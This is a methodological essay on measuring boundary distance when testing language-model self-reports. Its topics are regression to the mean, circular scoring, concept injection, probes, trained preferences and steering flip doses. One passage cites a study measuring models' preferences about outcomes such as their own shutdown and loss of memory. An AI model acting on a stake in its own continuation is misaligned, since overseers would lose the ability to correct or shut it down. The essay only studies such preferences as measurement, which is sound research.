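Many studies select a group of near-boundary cases and compare it with the rest. If the distance is noisy, the group will contain many cases that only appear close.

*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes the same problem in psychology. To show that people can learn or perceive something unconsciously, researchers often give participants separate tests of awareness and performance, then keep only those who score at or below chance on awareness. If this group still performs above chance, the researchers conclude that the performance was unconscious.

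The reasoning wrongly assumes that measurement errors cancel out within the selected group, as they do in the full sample. Low awareness scores are often partly due to error, so selecting participants with low scores favors those whose errors lowered their scores. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance scores correlated at 0.28. The average performance score was 101, where 0 was chance. Among participants with awareness scores of zero or less, the average was still 64.

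This is regression to the mean. A group that is extreme on one measure will be less extreme on any other measure that correlates imperfectly with it, including a repeat of the same measure. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the expected performance score is the correlation times the awareness score. The quarter of participants with the lowest awareness scores averaged −1.3, so the formula predicts a performance score of 0.28 × −1.3 = −0.36, and the simulation gave −0.34. The practice is still common, and *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* cites recent examples from work on subliminal perception and unconscious learning.

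The same thing happens when an experimenter selects cases that seem close to a boundary. Suppose the true distances, with a sign for the side of the boundary, and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero. Ignoring sign, cases that measure as exactly zero then have an average true distance of √(1 − ρ) times the average for all cases. With a reliability ρ of 0.7, that is 55%. If most cases lie well to one side, the selected group also shifts to that side. When the average case is 2 standard deviations into "prefers A", cases that measure as perfectly balanced are on average 0.6 standard deviations into it.

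On its own, this misclassification weakens a real pattern, because easy cases dilute the close group. It can create a false pattern when the experimenter also uses the same data to score the reports. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, researchers find no overall change in the activity of a group of neurons, so they sort the neurons by their starting activity. The neurons that started low then seem to increase, and those that started high seem to decrease. Random variation in the starting measurement would produce this result even if nothing had changed.

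The equivalent for self-reports is easy to calculate. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time for every pair in a study, so all pairs are equally far from the boundary, and it always correctly reports that it would pick A more often. The experimenter collects ten choices per pair, measures each pair's distance by how unevenly the choices split, and drops pairs that split five to five.

| Split in the ten choices that measure distance | Reports scored as wrong if the same ten choices set the reference state | Reports scored as wrong if ten other choices set it |
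|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 7–3 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 8–2 | 0.6% | 5.3% |

With one set of choices, the errors collect near the apparent boundary, as they would in the earlier plan with 200 conversations. A second set spreads the same total number of scoring errors evenly and exposes the false boundary cases. About 10% of the pairs will split 5–5 in the first set, but in the second the model will pick A an average of seven times out of ten for those same pairs.

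The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the noise. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the questions that three uncertainty measures rank as most uncertain for one model. For semantic entropy and the model's probability that its own answer is true, only 0.08 of the questions in either measure's top tenth were in both. About 15% of the questions in one group were therefore also in the other, where chance alone would give 10%. The closest pair of measures shared about 37%. Results about "close" cases may therefore concern largely different questions depending on the measure used.

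### A procedure with separate samples

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by giving each set of answers one job:

1. Use one set of answers to select the cases. (A study that keeps all its cases can skip this step.)
2. Measure the boundary distance of the selected cases from a second set, without reusing the distances from the selection.
3. Determine the reference state from a third set.
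4. Ask for the self-report in a new conversation that contains none of these answers.

The second step is necessary because the distances used for the selection are biased towards the boundary. Brain imaging researchers face the same problem when they choose which regions to analyse. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* mentions using an independent dataset for the selection as one solution, and credits the warning about double dipping to Kriegeskorte and colleagues.

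Splitting the data makes each measurement noisier. The reliability of an average of K answers is Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁), where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single answer. If ρ₁ is 0.3, an average of 30 answers has a reliability of 0.93, and an average of 10 has a reliability of 0.81. The experimenter can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the sets, repeating the analysis and averaging the two results.

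The sets should also use different wordings, with the option orders balanced within each set. The result can depend on which wordings go into which set. Li and Ni compared each of their language models with itself, testing one half of its prompt versions against the other half, so any apparent winner was false. When the comparison pooled the settings with and without solved examples, 18.7% of the splits still produced a winner. If the result of a self-report study changes when the sets swap roles, the wordings are probably not interchangeable.

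Results from some settings should not be averaged. In Li and Ni's study, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B without solved examples and 16.6 points above it with two examples. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Similarly, a model could prefer A in one setting and B in the other, and the average would place it near a boundary even though it isn't close to one in either setting. Li and Ni report results separately for any setting named in the claim, and average only over interchangeable settings.

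Separate samples remove only errors that change from one sample to the next. If every prompt lists option A first, position bias will affect all the sets alike. A judge that scores long answers lower will do so in every set, and a mistake in the answer key will also affect them all. With greedy decoding, splitting repeats of the same prompt into separate sets achieves nothing.

Separation also doesn't change the null curves or remove common causes. For example, a difficult question can make both the choice and the report less stable in every sample.

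## Taking distance from something the experimenter sets

A boundary distance computed from fresh samples is never wholly separate from the model's answers, because the same model produces both. The experimenter can instead set the distance in advance. One way is to build it into the question, for example by asking which of two nearly equal lengths is greater. Another is to train a model to have known preferences and calculate from them how close each choice is. Either way, the distance is set before the model produces any output, so chance in the outputs can't affect it. But the distance may be measured from the experimenter's boundary rather than the model's.

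### Lengths that are nearly equal

For *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, researchers asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured closeness with what they call the Quantity Margin:

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in a common base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. The margin is positive if the first quantity is larger, negative if the second is, and zero if they are equal. With metres as the base unit, the example gives 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer, but only just.

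Because the scale is logarithmic, the margin depends on the ratio of the quantities. A comparison of 1,100 m with 1,200 m also has a margin of −0.04, although the gap is 100 m instead of 10 cm. The experimenter's choice of scale therefore affects which items count as close. These researchers chose logarithms partly because they could decode the logarithmic margin from one model's activations much more accurately than the plain difference. They used this information from the model only to pick the scale, not to place individual items on it.

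They sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin into 18 bins, with narrower bins near zero, such as −0.2 to 0 and 0 to 0.2. Accuracy was high at large margins and fell sharply near zero. The pattern held for lengths and masses, all seven models and several wordings of the question. The margin isn't calculated from logits or samples, so the arithmetic of the circular test can't explain the drop.

These were not mistakes about the models themselves, however. If a model wrongly ranks 110 cm above 1.2 m and predicts that it will answer "110 cm", its self-report is correct. To test self-reports, an experimenter would need to add a question such as "If people asked you many times, in different words, whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, which answer would you give more often?" The model would answer in a new conversation, and the experimenter would score the report against the model's actual answers to the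 comparison. The most informative items would be those the model usually gets wrong, because an outsider who can convert units would predict the right answer and so be wrong about the model.

### When the model's boundary is elsewhere

For the added question, the relevant boundary is where the model's own answer changes, which may not be where the lengths are equal. The researchers also tested how well the margin predicts a model's preference between the two answers, measured as the difference between the answers' average log-probabilities. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the margin explained 69% of the variance in this preference across all items. It explained only 2.2% among items within 0.2 of the equal-length boundary, where one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

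Some of that fall is expected, because items in such a narrow band have nearly the same margin, and a quantity that hardly varies can't explain much. But the model's preferences within the band were far from random, since two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76% of their variance.

The two cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m because the larger number has the smaller unit. If the same lengths are written as 1.1 m and 1.2 m, the margin is unchanged, but the units match and the longer length has the larger number. One version could be hard and the other easy for a model that relies on these cues. If the number has enough weight, the model could even answer "110 cm" confidently and be wrong, while being far from its own boundary.

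A distance set by the experimenter is independent of the model's outputs, so chance variation in those outputs can't create a false pattern. But it is also less relevant, because many of the items it counts as close may not be close for the model. If so, a real pattern can disappear, and a flat error rate would be only weak evidence against the margin-for-error prediction.

Sometimes the mismatch is a simple shift. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* includes a task in which models judged whether the upper or lower of two circles was larger. When the circles were equal, Qwen 2.5 7B chose "below" about 12.5% of the time. The lower circle's radius had to be about 6% greater for both answers to be equally likely.

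Other categories have no objective boundary. In the same study, models judged whether shapes ranging from 0 (square-like) to 1 (a circle) were more angular or more round. The researchers had to estimate the boundary from each model's responses. It was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3, so a shape at 0.5 counts as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma 3.

Estimating the boundary this way uses the model's outputs again, but it does much less harm than in the circular test, where the chance result for each case helped determine that case's own distance. The boundary is a single number estimated from many trials, so an error in it shifts all the distances equally, and a chance result for one shape barely changes that shape's distance. Estimating the boundary from a separate set of trials removes even this small effect.

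Shifting a scale can't correct for an omitted factor that varies from case to case. When asked which of two cities had more people, Qwen was right 61.8% of the time, and the true population ratio predicted its individual choices only weakly. The choice depends on what the model recalls about each city, which the ratio doesn't capture.

A model may also be unable to report the category. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied how six models represent numbers around 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. In all six, the activations for numbers on opposite sides of these boundaries were further apart than the numbers' sizes alone would predict. Yet the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not report which category a number belonged to. Self-reports about a category like this would fail at every distance from the boundary.

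Cacioli repeated the analysis around 15 and 150, where the digit count stays the same, to check that the effect was specific to the boundary. A test of self-reports could use the same control, because a rise in errors that also appears around an arbitrary point on the scale is not specific to the boundary.

Most preferences have no external boundary either. To find one, researchers can tell a model to collect points, attach a stated penalty to one option and raise it until the model stops choosing that option. The experimenter sets the penalty, but the stopping point comes from the model's choices and may also depend on the method. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods to test eight models on the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory. Two of the methods raised a penalty in this way, and another asked the model to predict its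 own choice. In the five models with enough usable answers, only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's would remain if the method changed. A boundary found with one kind of question may therefore be the wrong one to compare with a self-report about another kind.

### Confidence along a gradient of evidence

An experimenter can also combine an external scale with verbal confidence. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient had either an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems related to depression. Each clinical feature had a weight hidden from the model. The sum of the weights placed a case at one of five levels, from strong evidence for the Alzheimer-type disorder to strong evidence for depression, with an even balance in the middle. At each level,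 some cases were clear, some contained conflicting features and some lacked information. GPT-4.1 nano received every case under three prompts and gave a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same response.

Confidence rose by 1.08 points for each unit of distance from the balance point. It was about 5 points lower when information was missing, but conflicting features made no significant difference. At a given distance, confidence was about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

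The model's diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, all of them cases with moderate evidence for the Alzheimer-type disorder. When such cases also contained conflicting features, the model was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. In cases with moderate evidence for depression and conflicting features, it was right every time, with an average confidence of 76%. The model also tended to diagnose depression in the evenly balanced cases. Its boundary therefore seems to lie on the Alzheimer side of the one Nazzal set.

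Sorting cases by distance alone would hide this. The two conditions with conflicting features have the same nominal distance, and pooling them gives an average confidence of 74% and accuracy of 72%. That looks like almost perfect self-assessment, even though the model was far too confident on one side and underconfident on the other. The experimenter should plot the two sides separately before combining them.

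The evidence for the shift is weak, because each condition had only nine trials (three cases, each under three prompts). Testing better models also requires harder cases. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same set, so there were none to plot against distance, although its confidence still varied with the evidence.

A confidence report can have its own boundary, separate from the task's. In another part of *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Qwen judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. It then saw its answer again and had to withhold it unless it thought the answer was at least 60% likely to be right. The contrast difference, which the researchers had set, predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.796. The size of the difference between the answers' logits, which comes from the model's outputs, did only somewhat better, at 0.840.

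But if withholding an answer means "this has less than a 60% chance of being right", the boundary is the contrast difference at which accuracy crosses 60%, not the point where the patches are equal. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. At least 78% of them must therefore have come from contrast levels at which the model was right more than 60% of the time. As self-reports, those decisions to withhold were wrong, and an experimenter who measured distance from equal contrast would misjudge how close the decisions were to the relevant boundary.

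(Reading them so literally may be unfair. The researchers chose the 60% instruction because more permissive ones made the model give almost every answer and stricter ones made it withhold almost every answer. The decisions are better evidence of which answers the model was surer of than of how sure it was.)

### Preferences set by training

An experimenter can use training to set a model's preferences, as well as choosing the questions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) devised a method for this in *Self-Interpretability*, which Atkinson and colleagues later adopted. The 2025 experiment used 100 fictional characters whose choices followed hidden weights. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each weight at random between −100 and 100, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices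 per character that followed these target weights.

The researchers next had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

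Models without this training stated weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models had learned, so common ideas about what people want in a condo can't account for the trained models' accuracy. The models also couldn't infer their preferences from earlier choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. But Plunkett and colleagues don't conclude that the models introspected, since training on the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly.

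A second round of training, which used the target weights as the correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. If an experimenter measures distance from target weights, characters used in that training don't belong in the test, because their weights would supply both the distance and the content of the reports.

### How far a pair is from indifference

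Each character prefers whichever option has the higher weighted sum. The preference for A over B is

D = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, aᵢ and bᵢ are its values for the two options, and the denominator is the attribute's full range. A positive D favours A, a negative D favours B, and at zero the character is indifferent. The boundary distance is the size of D.

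Suppose, for simplicity, that Macbeth cares about only two attributes, with a weight of +80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. Floor areas span 100 m² and ceiling heights span 2 m. Condo B has 100 m² and a 2.6 m ceiling. Condo A has a 3 m ceiling, which is higher by 0.2 of the range and lowers A's score by 8 points relative to B. If A has 110 m², its extra area is 0.1 of the range and adds 8 points, so Macbeth is indifferent between the two condos.

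The model may not have learned these weights exactly. The last column shows the same pairs if it actually learned +70 and −50.

| Floor area of A | D from the target weights | D from the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m² | 0 | −3 |
| 112 m² | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| 120 m² | +8 | +4 |
| 150 m² | +32 | +25 |

The experimenter's boundary is at 110 m² and the model's is at about 114 m². For the two larger condos, the difference hardly matters. At 112 m², the target weights favour A but the model prefers B. If the experimenter took the target weights as the reference state, the model's truthful report that it prefers B would seem wrong.

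Learned weights place the boundary better, but the experimenter has to estimate them from the model's choices, which are outputs. This matters more when the choices are few or include test cases. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices per character, so each one has little influence on the weights. Atkinson and colleagues estimated five weights from the model's A and B probabilities in 16 decisions. If one of the 16 is also a test case, its own probability helps determine its distance from the boundary. Estimating the weights from pairs that aren't test cases avoids this.

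The gaps between target and learned weights may not be random, either. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that they come partly from common-sense preferences that remained after training, such as one for larger condos. The same preferences could shift the self-reports in the same direction.

It makes sense to run the analysis with both distances. If errors rise near the boundary with both, shared outputs are an unlikely cause. If they rise only with the learned weights, the target boundary may be in the wrong place for the model, or the estimate may share noise with the choices used for scoring. Repeating the estimate with separate choices can help distinguish these explanations.

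### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to vary an external distance in fine steps, measure the model's state and its self-report separately, and plot the errors against the distance. Gondil's refusal study used external harm levels, but only five. Studies that inject a concept into a model's activations set the concept's strength inside the model instead.

Temperature seems ideal for this purpose because the experimenter sets it exactly. Comșa and Shanahan introduced the test, in which a model reports whether its temperature is high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* ran four models at 21 settings between 0 and 2, but compared their self-reports with other models' guesses only at settings of 0.5 or less and 1.5 or more. Accuracy was no better than chance even at these extremes, so errors had no room to become more common in between.

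Including mid-range temperatures wouldn't be enough to fix the test, because neither study gives the models a cutoff above which a temperature counts as high. The model also writes its report at the temperature being tested, so a high setting makes the report itself more random.

Trained preferences are more promising, and Plunkett and colleagues have published their data. Their models reported weights, not choices between pairs. An experimenter could calculate a choice from the reported weights and compare it with the model's actual choice, but the method itself would produce the expected result. Small errors in the weights reverse the sign of D only when D is close to zero, so the calculation produces errors near the boundary even though the model never reported on any individual pair.

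The sign of a single weight makes a better test. "As Macbeth, the model prefers high ceilings" is true if the weight for ceiling height is positive and false if it is negative, so the boundary is zero. The distance is the size of the target weight, and the report is the sign of the stated weight. Each model has 500 such weights. The experimenter could determine the reference state by offering the model new pairs of condos that differ only in ceiling height and recording which one it usually picks.

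The following table gives the expected share of reports with the wrong sign at different correlations between stated and actual weights. It assumes that the actual weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100 and that the stated weights are normally distributed around a straight line.

| Correlation | Weight of 10 | Weight of 50 | Weight of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.54 | 46% | 29% | 16% |
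| 0.25 | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| −0.25 | 52% | 59% | 66% |

GPT-4o's correlation is 0.54, and at that level errors should be about three times as common for a weight of 10 as for a weight of 90. Scatter in the reports is enough to produce this pattern, even without shared outputs. The contrast is greater when the reports are more accurate, and it reverses when the correlation is negative. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of several sizes, the stated weights of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with the weights behind their choices, although the choices followed the target weights well.

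Their largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is the one whose reports became accurate only late in training. Its early and late versions correspond to the rows for 0.25 and 0.83 in the table, but they differ much less in how well their choices fit the target weights (0.82 and 0.92). Both versions have the same target weights and can answer the same questions, so a pattern caused only by the questions or the scoring should appear in both. If coarse but accurate reporting is the cause, the rise near zero should be much steeper in the late version.

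The 64 single-character models that Atkinson and colleagues built on these two versions are more closely matched. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models' choices correlated at 0.9 or higher with the target weights, while the match between reports and choices was below 0.3 in one model and above 0.9 in the other. The target boundary is therefore nearly right for both models.

The late improvement may be specific to this setup. In Gemma 4 models, accurate reports either developed together with accurate choices or didn't develop. The early Qwen3 version's reports were also much better with written reasoning switched on, so the experimenter has to use the same reasoning setting for both versions.

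Even if the sign test gives a clear result, some of the extra errors near the boundary could occur because the model learned small weights poorly, not because its reports are too coarse. An attribute with a weight near zero changes few choices in the training data, so the model has less opportunity to learn it. Training on more pairs that differ only in those attributes would give the model more opportunity to learn them, without changing the target weights or the distances.

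## Setting or reading distance inside the model

Training sets a preference only approximately, so the experimenter's boundary and the model's can still differ. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can set or measure the state more directly. They can add a change of known size and ask the model about it, read the state with a probe before requesting the report, or measure how far they must shift the activations to change the model's choice. But an internal measurement can still share a source with the report.

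### Injecting a concept at a known strength

In concept injection, the experimenter steers a model with a vector that represents a concept and asks whether it notices anything. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic built vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry". To make the vector for "dust", he took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

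Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, identified the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at strength 2 in the best layer, and about as often at strength 4. It usually did not report weaker injections. Under stronger ones, it often talked about the concept without identifying it as injected, or produced garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

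Success therefore rises and then falls with strength, and the fall is weak evidence about self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that two large open models became less coherent as the strength increased. It calculates detection rates only from responses coherent enough to judge, so the rates at high strengths describe a selected group of responses. Experimenters who do this should report how many responses they excluded at each strength.

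The yes-or-no answer is more informative than the name of the concept, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" for cases like this, where an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state being reported. They argue that the yes-or-no answer avoids the problem because a vector for "all caps", for example, has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. In a later edit to their post, they concede that even this answer might not avoid it.

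*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that setting distance by injection can fail. In Llama 3.1 8B, a strong injection in the earliest layer raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the question was about an injection, and by 3.22 when the question was one with an obvious answer of no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Detection in this model could therefore improve with strength just because the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Each new model needs this control at every strength tested.

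### The detection threshold is a different kind of boundary

In these experiments, "boundary" usually means the detection threshold, the strength at which a model starts to report an injection. This threshold is a property of the reports, whereas the state they describe, whether anyone injected a concept, changes at strength zero. If an experimenter defines the threshold as the strength at which the model reports an injection half the time, half the reports at the threshold are wrong by definition. Measuring distance from strength zero avoids this circularity.

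A preference also has cases at many distances on both sides of its boundary, whereas "no injection" is a single point. Lindsey found that subtracting a concept vector was about as easy to detect as adding one, so injected cases lie on both sides of zero, with no range of uninjected cases between them. By the margin-for-error principle, a model could never know that it had *not* received an injection, because there is always a similar case with an injection too weak to notice. Opus 4.1 still gave the right answer in every control trial, but as with Henrietta and her glass, the absence of errors doesn't establish knowledge.

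The threshold can also move while the strength stays the same. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. At strength 4, the model detected about 39% of injections overall, but 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". At strength 2, it detected 10.8% overall. Removing the direction in the activations that produces refusals raised that rate to 63.8% and raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

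These numbers don't establish that the altered model was more sensitive. By the d′ formula, 63.8% and 7.3% give a sensitivity of 1.81. The original model would have the same sensitivity if its true false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, which could easily go undetected in a few hundred control trials. Removing the refusal direction may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes" on any trial.

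The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an earlier exchange, and stopped before asking about them. The model then gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. Adding a document about how a model could access its earlier activations raised this to 39.9%, while the probability of a false "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

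A comparison between two injections has a boundary more like that of a preference. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. The boundary is where the strengths are equal, and the distance from it is the difference between them. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trains small models to introspect and tests them on the same task, because a general shift towards "yes" can't produce the right answer.

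In the fourth layer, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, where chance is 50%. It did worse for 3 and 5, which matches the margin-for-error prediction. But it was right only 73% of the time for 2 and 6, which have the same difference as 3 and 7 and a larger ratio. So neither the difference nor the ratio ranks all the pairs correctly by accuracy. The study used only four pairs of strengths, too few to establish which scale the model's errors follow.

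### A constant answer with varying confidence

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported that none of eight open models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, could detect whether their computation had been altered. Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, replaced or added noise to parts of the models' activations, and compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing was changed. In the two models tested most extensively, the yes-or-no reports had a combined AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the alterations did not represent a concept, so the result doesn't directly contradict the findings on Opus 4.1.

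The scoring method could register success. Ferrara trained a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report such alterations, and the copy was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the alterations used directions that were not in its training.

Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported no change in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that produced a usable answer, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. But its average confidence in that answer was 0.620 after an alteration and 0.858 after a sham, and this confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. An experimenter who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would find the same error rate at every distance and miss any graded response.

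The 0.647 is weaker evidence than it looks. It was the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara didn't correct for that. The alteration might also have lowered the confidence by disrupting the process that produces it. Ferrara calls this leakage, as opposed to access, in which one part of the model uses information about the state of another. The proposed test is whether detection persists when alterations are so weak that they barely affect the model's output. Ferrara couldn't run this test because there was almost no detection to attribute to either leakage or access. The rates of "yes" after alterations and shams differed by only 0.0014.

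Here too, the rule for missing answers can determine the sign of a small effect. In a further set of runs on three models, 14.4% of answers were unusable after an alteration and 11.1% after a sham. Counting the unusable answers as "no change" turned a d′ of 0.022 into −0.061.

### Equal strengths can have unequal effects

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced some of the components behind such reports. They kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten token positions or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". The three models gave the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

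The researchers then swapped outputs between runs for attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models reported the router's position 38% to 40% of the time and the gate's only 3% to 5%.

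The most relevant finding for boundary distance comes from concepts that Zou and colleagues injected at equal strength. Concepts that were easier to locate caused changes in the gate heads that were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as those from harder concepts, but these changes lined up 1.13 to 3.85 times as well with what the heads respond to. The length of the added vector is therefore a poor measure of how far an injection moves the model towards reporting it. Comparing different strengths of the same concept can reduce this problem, but the study used only one strength per model.

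Using the response of the gate heads as the distance would measure closeness to a "yes", not closeness to the boundary of the state, because the researchers chose these heads for their effect on the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has the same limitation for this purpose, because it finds its "gate features" by ranking features according to how strongly they favour "No" over "Yes".

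### Reading a probe before asking for the report

A probe can measure the distance of a natural state, such as a preference, without altering the model. It gives an activation *h* the score

score = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖,

where w is the probe's direction, ‖w‖ is its length, and b sets the position of the boundary. The sign of the score gives the category, and its size is the boundary distance. The experimenter should read *h* before the request for the report, since a rating question can itself shift the probe's reading.

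The labels used to train the probe matter as much as the timing. Ferrara trained probes to distinguish altered runs from sham runs, so the labels came from the experimenter. On 48 activations not used in training, accuracy was 95.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% for a Mistral model, although both models' reports were at chance. Ferrara also retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels. About one in twenty of these retrained probes reached at least 62.5% accuracy, so with so few test cases, a score of 60% would not be evidence that a probe had found anything.

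These probes detect a change that the experimenter imposed. For a natural preference, the experimenter needs another source of labels, and trained preferences like Macbeth's could supply them. The experimenter would describe two condos in the prompt, read the activation at the end of the description, and label it with the condo that the target weights favour. The experimenter would ask for a report afterwards.

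The probe might then learn Macbeth's preferences from the labels instead of reading them from the activations. The preference D is a weighted sum of attributes, so a probe that finds floor area and ceiling height in the activations can work out the weights from the labels, even if the model prefers neither condo. To prevent this, the experimenter can train the probe on some characters and test it on others with different weights. They should also test the probe on the original model, before the preference training. If it works equally well on that model, it isn't reading a trained preference.

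A model might also compute its preference only when asked for it. An early probe would then find nothing, and the experiment would provide no evidence about the reports. If the probe does work, the distance and the report still both depend on the same description of the condos, unless the experimenter words it differently for each.

### How the model's own answers restore the circularity

Labeling each case with the model's own answer is easier. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this for 16 models, training a probe to predict each model's yes-or-no answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its purpose is to shift how readily the models act, and the models' own answers are suitable labels for that, but not for measuring boundary distance.

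A logistic regression probe trained on the model's answers estimates the log-odds of those answers. If the model samples its answers at temperature T, the log-odds of "yes" are m/T, where m is the logit margin. A probe that fits well therefore recovers the logit margin, and using it as the distance repeats the circular test based on P(yes). Using greedy answers as labels doesn't solve the problem, because they are determined by the sign of the same margin.

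Zou and colleagues used two kinds of label. They computed a direction that separates trials in which the model reported a position from trials in which it answered "none", so these labels came from the model's reports. They also grouped activations into clusters and matched the clusters to the true injection positions. These second labels are independent of the reports because the researchers set the positions themselves.

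Reading boundary distance from an earlier layer doesn't remove the circularity if the token is the same. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations in intermediate layers into token probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the output. This is evidence that the final layers suppress a signal. But a boundary distance based on this probability would still come from the same token as the report and be expressed as the probability of the report's own words.

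### The smallest push that changes the choice

The flip dose is the smallest amount of steering that changes a model's choice. It measures how robust a choice is, which can differ from how probable it is. No published study appears to have used it as a boundary distance.

Suppose a model prefers writing a poem (A) to checking a spreadsheet (B). The experimenter builds a vector from texts unrelated to the test that pushes the model towards spreadsheets. They add it at increasing doses until the greedy choice changes from A to B, then repeatedly halve the interval in which the change occurred. If that interval is initially 0 to 8, seven halvings locate the dose at which the choice changes to within about 0.06.

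The numbers in this table are invented. They describe three pairs of tasks in which the model initially chooses the poem. Steering in a middle layer affects each pair differently, while steering near the output lowers every margin by 1.0 per unit of dose.

| Pair | Logit margin | Margin lost per unit, middle layer | Flip dose, middle layer | Flip dose, near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
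| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

At temperature 1, the model chooses the poem 88% of the time in both pair 1 and pair 2, but the push needed to flip its choice (the flip dose) is only a quarter as large in pair 2 as in pair 1. Pair 3 is the closest to the boundary by logit margin but the farthest by flip dose in the middle layer. Near the output, the flip dose is the same as the logit margin.

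The collapse near the output follows from how a model computes its logits. The margin there is u · h, where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the output vectors of the two answer tokens. Adding a dose λ of the vector v changes the margin by λ(u · v), which is the same for every case. The flip dose is therefore the margin divided by a constant. (Most models rescale the activation just before this step, so the flip dose also depends on the activation's size, but it ranks cases in much the same order if the sizes are similar.)

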